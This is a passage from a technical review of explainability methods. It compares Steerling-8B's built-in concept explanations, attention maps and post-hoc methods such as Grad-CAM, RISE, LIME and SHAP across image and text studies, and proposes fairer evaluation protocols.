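Steerling-8B also shows why validity must be trained separately. After the first stage, the researchers tried to steer the model by adding a concept's direction to its features. For roughly a third of the concepts, the corresponding unit never became active, however strongly they added the direction. They concluded that the model's training had not included such changes. After the second stage, which included short training phases with added concepts, the average score for expressing the chosen concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2.

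### What the built-in explanations cost

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% across seven standard tests, compared with 48.2% for Llama 2 7B, 60.0% for Llama 3 8B and 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B. Madsen and colleagues put the average gap between Steerling-8B and comparable open models at about 10% and note that those models used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The gap was wider after instruction training, which teaches a model to answer requests. Steerling-8B then averaged 33.6% on six tests, compared with 55.4% for Llama 3 8B and 51.7% for OLMo 2 7B.

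These models differ in data, computation and training method, so the gap does not measure the effect of interpretability alone. To isolate the effect of the concept module, the researchers trained smaller models with and without it. They found no sign of a penalty that grows with scale. But the trend is harder to extrapolate because the smallest models had an unusual handicap. The module made up about 89% of the weights in a 10-million-weight model, compared with about 4% in Steerling-8B.

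That comparison also doesn't measure the drawbacks of masked training, because both models in each pair used the same training method. Masking more than half of the tokens late in the first stage lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about a quarter from its peak. The second stage, which used more varied masking and a different mix of data, raised the score to 46.4%.

Guide Labs reported these results itself and has an interest in showing that such models are competitive. The results reasonably support using such a model when a team is choosing a new one and can accept weaker performance in return for explanations that training supports. Madsen and colleagues also fix the list of concepts and the meaning of a hidden token before training, so explanations from different training runs at least use the same terms. The scores can still differ between runs, as the studies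 of random seeds suggest.

A bank that replaced its model with one built this way could give better reasons for future decisions, but a customer it refused last year using the old model would still need an explanation of that model.

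## Direct comparisons of attention models and post-hoc methods

In *Comparison of attention models and post-hoc explanation methods for embryo stage identification*, Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) tested the two kinds of explanation side by side on microscope images. Attention models did better on some metrics and post-hoc methods on others, but much of the difference may come from the networks rather than the explanation maps.

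### Nine kinds of map for embryo images

IVF clinics photograph embryos as they grow because the timing of each stage helps embryologists decide which embryos to transfer. Gomez and colleagues trained networks to recognise 16 stages, using 352 videos for training and validation and another 352 for testing. A plain ResNet-50 reached an accuracy of 71.0%, and four attention models built on ResNet-50 reached between 70.2% and 71.3%. The four were an Attention Branch Network; B-CNN, which computes its attention map with a convolutional module; InterByParts, which detects learned prototypes of object parts; and BR-NPA, which derives its attention from the features without extra weights.

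The researchers explained the plain network with RISE, three relatives of Grad-CAM, and a baseline called the activation map. The Grad-CAM relatives differ in how they weight the feature maps. Grad-CAM++ uses only positive gradients, Score-CAM masks the image with each feature map, and Ablation-CAM removes each feature map in turn. The activation map is the unweighted average of the last layer's feature maps.

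Seven metrics scored the maps on 100 test images. Three hide the areas a map marks as important and give better scores for a large fall in the network's confidence. The other four keep or reveal those areas and give better scores for high confidence. The table gives each map's average rank in the two groups, where 1 is best. The last two columns show how much confidence the network lost when the test dimmed the important areas (a large loss is better) or the other areas (a small loss is better).

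| Map | Type | Rank, hiding | Rank, revealing | Loss, important areas dimmed | Loss, other areas dimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BR-NPA | Attention | 1.67 | 8.00 | 88.7% | 91.0% |
| InterByParts | Attention | 2.33 | 8.50 | 87.9% | 90.1% |
| B-CNN | Attention | 4.33 | 5.50 | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Ablation-CAM | Post-hoc | 4.33 | 3.00 | 32.8% | 11.1% |
| Grad-CAM++ | Post-hoc | 5.67 | 3.25 | 38.3% | 14.0% |
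| Score-CAM | Post-hoc | 5.67 | 2.75 | 36.2% | 10.8% |
| Attention Branch Network | Attention | 6.67 | 5.50 | 47.5% | 59.1% |
| RISE | Post-hoc | 6.67 | 3.75 | 43.6% | 13.7% |
| Activation map | Post-hoc | 7.67 | 4.75 | 32.5% | 39.7% |

BR-NPA and InterByParts rank highest on metrics that hide important areas, and B-CNN ties with Ablation-CAM for third. On metrics that reveal important areas, all five post-hoc maps rank above all four attention models. Gomez and colleagues conclude that whether a metric hides or reveals areas affects which type of explanation it favours.

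Results on some individual metrics differ from the averages. The Attention Branch Network and B-CNN rank first on insertion correlation, one of the revealing metrics, while Ablation-CAM ranks first on deletion correlation, one of the hiding metrics.

### What the networks contribute to the scores

All five post-hoc maps come from the same network, a plain ResNet-50, while each attention map comes from a different one, so the nine results are not independent. If they were independent and the rankings were random, the post-hoc maps would take the first five places only once in 126 times. But if a map's score depended mainly on its network, the five post-hoc maps would rank next to each other, and they would come first whenever the ResNet-50 was the best of the five networks, which would happen by chance one time in five.

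Gomez and colleagues argue that accuracy can't explain the differences in the scores, because all the networks are about equally accurate. This is reasonable, but networks that are equally accurate on complete images may still react differently to masked ones.

The last two columns of the table show that BR-NPA and InterByParts lost about 90% of their confidence whichever part of the image the test dimmed. A network that loses confidence under any masking will score well on metrics that reward a loss of confidence and badly on metrics that reward keeping it, whatever its map shows. The two rankings may therefore partly reflect how sensitive the networks are to masking. This is an inference from the published scores, which do not include random maps. Scoring random maps on each network would test it.

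The losses may also be large because a map with a few small bright spots leaves little of the image visible when the test dims everything else, so almost any network would lose confidence. In a separate study of bird photographs, Gomez and colleagues found that the average brightness of BR-NPA's maps was only about 6% of their maximum. But this sparsity doesn't explain why BR-NPA lost nearly as much confidence when the test dimmed only the bright spots. Either its predictions depend heavily on those spots or even a small disturbance lowers its confidence. Shuffling the cells of its maps would help to decide between these explanations. The original maps' 88.7% reduction in confidence would be strong evidence of faithfulness if the shuffled maps reduced it by only 10%, but poor evidence if they still reduced it by 85%.

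The maps also differ in resolution. The plain network's last feature maps have 14 by 14 cells, while BR-NPA's have 56 by 56. On images of 448 by 448 pixels, each cell covers 1,024 pixels for the plain network and 64 for BR-NPA. BR-NPA's maps can therefore mark small details that the other maps cannot. Because the cells differ in size, hiding them one at a time also damages the image in a different pattern.

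The finer maps look more informative. At one early stage, BR-NPA highlighted the pronuclei (the nuclei of the egg and sperm), which are visible only then, while Score-CAM highlighted the whole embryo. Gomez and colleagues caution that this does not prove that BR-NPA relies on more relevant features, because low resolution alone may explain why the plain network's maps are blurred.

The embryo study presents its results as a reply to Bastings and Filippova, who prefer post-hoc methods because these take the whole computation into account. But Bastings and Filippova were comparing ways to explain a single model. The embryo study did not apply any post-hoc method to BR-NPA, so it cannot show whether BR-NPA's attention describes BR-NPA better than RISE or Grad-CAM++ would.

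### The opposite result on birds

The bird study used several of the same methods, but its results reverse part of the pattern. The table gives deletion scores (lower is better) and insertion scores (higher is better). The first row shows the range for all the post-hoc maps.

| Maps | Deletion, embryos | Deletion, birds | Insertion, embryos | Insertion, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc maps of ResNet-50 | 0.095–0.134 | 0.0161–0.0362 | 0.308–0.457 | 0.16–0.27 |
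| B-CNN | 0.077 | 0.0208 | 0.221 | 0.30 |
| BR-NPA | 0.071 | 0.0155 | 0.261 | 0.49 |
| InterByParts | 0.088 | 0.0811 | 0.115 | 0.48 |

On the insertion metric, every post-hoc map beat every attention model on embryos, but on birds all five attention models that Gomez and colleagues tested beat all six post-hoc maps. InterByParts went from last place on embryos to second on birds. The deletion rankings also changed, with three of the five attention models getting the worst scores on birds, although BR-NPA narrowly kept first place.

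So revealing metrics don't always favour post-hoc methods. But the bird study doesn't show that attention maps are better either, because it also compares different networks and uses only the first of the several attention maps that the attention models produce for each image.

### Several maps of the same image classifier

Comparing maps of one frozen network avoids the main problem with the embryo study. Jia and colleagues did this as part of a test on wafer maps, small images that show the defective chips on a silicon wafer. Their networks had to recognise nine defect patterns. The table shows deletion scores with the removed pixels set to zero. Lower scores are better.

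| Network | Random order | Grad-CAM | Attention rollout | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 with attention modules | 0.498 | 0.486 | – | 0.091 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.508 | 0.544 | – | 0.130 |
| ViT-Tiny (a small vision transformer) | 0.480 | 0.492 | 0.221 | 0.093 |

The random scores are similar for all three networks, so differences in their fragility cannot explain much of the gap between the maps. On ViT-Tiny, attention rollout performed far better than Grad-CAM, which did no better than a random order. Attention from the last layer alone scored 0.367, so combining the layers helped. RISE performed better than all of them, though the deletion test may favour it.

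Jia and colleagues suggest that a map is more faithful when the method reads the components that the network uses to decide. The results for rollout and Grad-CAM on ViT-Tiny fit this idea, but two further tests limit how far it applies. When blurred pixels replaced the removed ones, rollout's score rose from 0.221 to 0.693, while Grad-CAM's score on ResNet18 rose only from 0.486 to 0.559, which reversed their order. On a second dataset, photographs of industrial products, rollout scored 0.770 on ViT-Tiny and RISE scored 0.656. Grad-CAM beat RISE on the other three networks, including Swin-Tiny, a transformer that keeps its features in a spatial grid.

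Rollout nevertheless matched the defects people had marked in those photographs better than any other map. Its overlap with them was 0.244 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.116 for RISE on the same network. Rollout would have looked like the best explanation of the transformer if overlap had been the only test, but the deletion test suggests it was a poor one.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared attention and gradient methods on one transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They noticed that the comparison was also unfair because Grad-CAM produces a separate map for each class, while last-layer attention and rollout produce one map for all classes. They therefore added a version of Grad-CAM that averages the maps over the classes, using the absolute values of the gradients.

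| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.512 | 0.505 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.407 | 0.562 |
| Attention rollout | 0.413 | 0.565 |
| Grad-CAM for one class | 0.336 | 0.637 |
| Grad-CAM averaged over classes | 0.475 | 0.528 |

Grad-CAM was clearly better than attention with class information and worse without it. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that part of the advantage of class-specific methods comes from this information. Their averaging may also have weakened Grad-CAM in other ways, and they don't claim that their version without class information is the best possible one. Class information is still an advantage when a doctor asks why the model predicted "malignant", because the doctor needs a map for that class. Comparisons should therefore report Grad-CAM both with and without class information.

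These scores come from removing image patches inside the transformer's attention computation. When the researchers instead painted the patches black, with a value far outside the normal range of the scans, the class-specific methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358 and a random order scored 0.355. The damage to the image hid almost every difference between the methods. The study also used only one network, which classified just 57% of the test scans correctly.

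An explanation that adds up exactly to the prediction can still score worse than a post-hoc method. *qZACH-ViT* (Angelakis, 2026) presents a small medical image classifier that computes evidence for each class at every patch and averages it to get the class score. Several post-hoc methods applied to the same classifier scored better than this patch evidence on individual metrics. As with CAM, the patch evidence does not explain how the earlier layers computed the features.

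### Attention and post-hoc scores for text

Comparisons on text have more often used the same model for both kinds of explanation. *Generating Token-Level Explanations for Natural Language Inference* (2019) compared two ways of choosing the important words in a network with attention that judges whether one sentence follows from another. One took the words with attention above a threshold, and the other ran LIME on the network. LIME's choices were closer to the words that people had picked as reasons, and only LIME found good words in the first sentence of each pair. But the black-box methods, including LIME, were about a thousand times slower.

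This is a fair comparison of two explanations of one network, but agreement with people measures only plausibility.

*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) instead measured how much a model's output fell after removing the words or image regions that each method scored highest. In older attention models, the average drop was 0.248 for attention, 0.310 for a method based on input gradients, 0.370 for Integrated Gradients and 0.060 for random scores. All the drops were smaller in transformers, where attention did better than the input-gradient method (0.136 against 0.090) and random scores gave 0.028. Whether gradients beat raw attention therefore depended on the model family, much as it did in the later tests on large language models by Basu and Chakraborty.

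The similarity of two explanations depends on both the method and the model. *Many Faces of Feature Importance* (Lai, Cai and Tan, 2019) compared built-in scores with LIME and SHAP for four types of text classifier. In one restaurant review, attention and LIME shared five of their top ten words for an LSTM but only one for BERT, a transformer. Across three tasks, LIME's explanations of different models tended to be more alike than the models' built-in scores were. Lai and colleagues suggest that this is because LIME depends only on a model's predictions, not on its internal workings.

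In detecting fake hotel reviews, two models' important words sometimes overlapped less when the models gave a text the same label than when they gave it different labels.

### Why agreement between methods is weak evidence

Jain and Wallace's first argument against attention was that it correlated weakly with gradients and leave-one-out scores. Other researchers then treated a higher correlation as a sign that they had made attention more faithful. This assumes that the methods used as the standard are right, or at least agree with one another.

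*Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) checked whether they do. It applied LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT (which compares a network's internal activity with its activity on a reference input) and two versions of SHAP to classifiers for five text datasets. The table gives the average Kendall's τ, excluding pairs of post-hoc methods that share most of their algorithm.

| Model | Between post-hoc methods | Between attention and post-hoc methods |
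|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| DistilBERT (a small transformer) | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Both | 0.27 | 0.17 |

For the LSTM, attention differed from the other methods, as Jain and Wallace had found. For DistilBERT, the post-hoc methods agreed with each other even less than they agreed with attention. Almost all of them would fail if judged by agreement. The two versions of SHAP are meant to estimate the same quantity, yet their correlation on DistilBERT was between 0.04 and 0.18.

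High agreement between methods can be just as misleading. For the LSTM on film reviews, Integrated Gradients and the version of SHAP derived from it had a correlation of 0.94, but they share much of their calculation and so would probably share its errors.

In a longer version of the study, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, also point out that similar explanations can have a low rank correlation. In one film review, almost all the methods highlighted the word "technically", but the average correlation was 0.01. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose two methods score a sentence of ten words. Both put the same two words first and second, but they rank the other eight in opposite orders. They then order 17 of the 45 pairs of words in the same way and 28 differently, so

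$$\tau=\frac{17-28}{45}\approx-0.24$$

A reader who looks only at the two most important words would see identical explanations, while the correlation suggests that they conflict.

The third objection is that there may be no single correct ranking. If two words contradict each other, it is unclear which is more important.

Neely and colleagues first recommended evaluating explanations with established diagnostic tests instead of by agreement between methods. In the longer version of their paper, they suggest asking people whether explanations match their intuition, possibly together with such tests. Without the tests, plausible explanations would score well whether or not they were faithful.

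More recent evidence supports their doubts about agreement. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP and other methods with the effects of direct interventions. It examined features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another model's internal activity into separate features. Methods that agreed more with one another did not match the effects of the interventions any better. The methods performed well above chance at recognising a sentiment signal that the researchers had inserted, but could not locate signals that they had deleted. Tests with a known answer can therefore reveal failures that cannot be found by checking agreement alone, and they should cover more than one kind of change.

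### How to make the comparison fair

A clinic would need separate tests to determine whether BR-NPA's attention is a good explanation and whether BR-NPA should replace the clinic's plain ResNet-50.

For the first question, researchers should freeze BR-NPA and compute its attention map on that network, along with maps from RISE and the methods related to Grad-CAM. The weights and the network's response to masking would then be the same for every map, so differences in score could not come from differences between networks. The plain ResNet-50 has no attention map, but running the same post-hoc methods on it would show how much their scores change when only the network changes.

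The maps also need the same resolution. Averaging blocks of 4 by 4 cells reduces BR-NPA's 56 by 56 map to 14 by 14. If BR-NPA then loses its lead, the lead came from the finer grid. Researchers should report the original map as well, since fine detail can help users.

The scaling of a map's scores affects the comparison because several metrics multiply the image by the map. Four cells with scores of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0 leave 42.5% of the brightness on average. Squaring the scores keeps the cells in the same order but reduces the remaining brightness to 32%. Hiding or revealing the same share of pixels for every map, such as the top 15%, removes this difference. It also avoids comparing a map with a few narrow spots to one that leaves most of the image visible. If only some of the maps are class-specific, the comparison should include versions with and without the class.

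Random maps show how much of a score comes from masking alone. If $D_{\text{map}}$ is a map's deletion score and $D_{\text{random}}$ is the average for random maps on the same network, the relative improvement is

$$g=\frac{D_{\text{random}}-D_{\text{map}}}{D_{\text{random}}}$$

In the wafer test, $g$ was 0.54 for rollout on ViT-Tiny, 0.02 for Grad-CAM on ResNet18 and −0.07 for Grad-CAM on DenseNet121. Correcting for the scores of random maps in this way could reverse the order of the embryo networks. BR-NPA had a better deletion score (0.071) than Ablation-CAM on the plain network (0.095). But if random maps scored 0.075 on BR-NPA and 0.190 on the plain network, $g$ would be only 0.05 for BR-NPA and 0.50 for Ablation-CAM. The random maps should have the same resolution and spread of values as the real ones. Shuffling the cells of a real map preserves both but breaks up connected regions,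 so the test should also include maps in which a whole region is moved to a random place.

A single training run cannot show whether a good result comes from the design or the random seed. Angelakis trained every version of the classifier with ten seeds on each of seven datasets. Jia and colleagues used three seeds, and the average deletion score of each type of network had a standard deviation of less than 0.02 across those seeds. They replaced one seed for Swin-Tiny because it had produced a degenerate network. A comparison of systems should report such failures, since a team that adopted the design might have them too. Trained explainers also need their own repeated runs, as does RISE, because its masks are random.

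Researchers should choose a method's settings with one metric and test it with another. Otherwise the method may start with an advantage, as T-TAME did on average drop. The final tests should include both hiding and revealing parts of the image, with more than one way of filling the hidden parts. If the methods rank differently across these tests, researchers should report all the results instead of an average rank.

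A test with a known answer would also be useful, such as one that plants a mark in the images like the red dot described earlier. Researchers should first confirm that the network's prediction follows the mark when they move it to other images. Because this test requires training a new network, it evaluates the explanation method but not the clinic's existing classifier.

The second question is about whole systems, so here the networks may differ, and each should come with its best explanation. Accuracy is not enough to compare them, because the plain ResNet-50 and BR-NPA, at 71.0% and 70.7%, could still disagree on as many as 58% of the images in an average video. The comparison should also report how often the two networks make the same prediction and list the cases where they don't. Angelakis did this after converting classifiers to a more compact number format. The predictions matched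 in 99.975% of 964,920 comparisons and changed in about 240. Across 3,600 pairs of maps, the top tenth of patches overlapped by 97% on average. With both results, a user can judge how closely the new version's explanations resemble the old one's. Gomez and colleagues also call for user studies, which could measure whether embryologists notice more of a system's mistakes when they see its maps.

The total computation includes any training a team has to do. BR-NPA produces its map along with the prediction, while RISE needed 4,000 masked images for each map. But a clinic that already has a ResNet-50 would first have to train BR-NPA. The embryo study trained its networks with ten passes through about 26,900 images. If a backward pass again counts as two forward passes, that equals about 800,000 forward passes, or 200 RISE maps, not counting the search for good settings. For a trained explainer,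 the total also includes training it for each version of the classifier.
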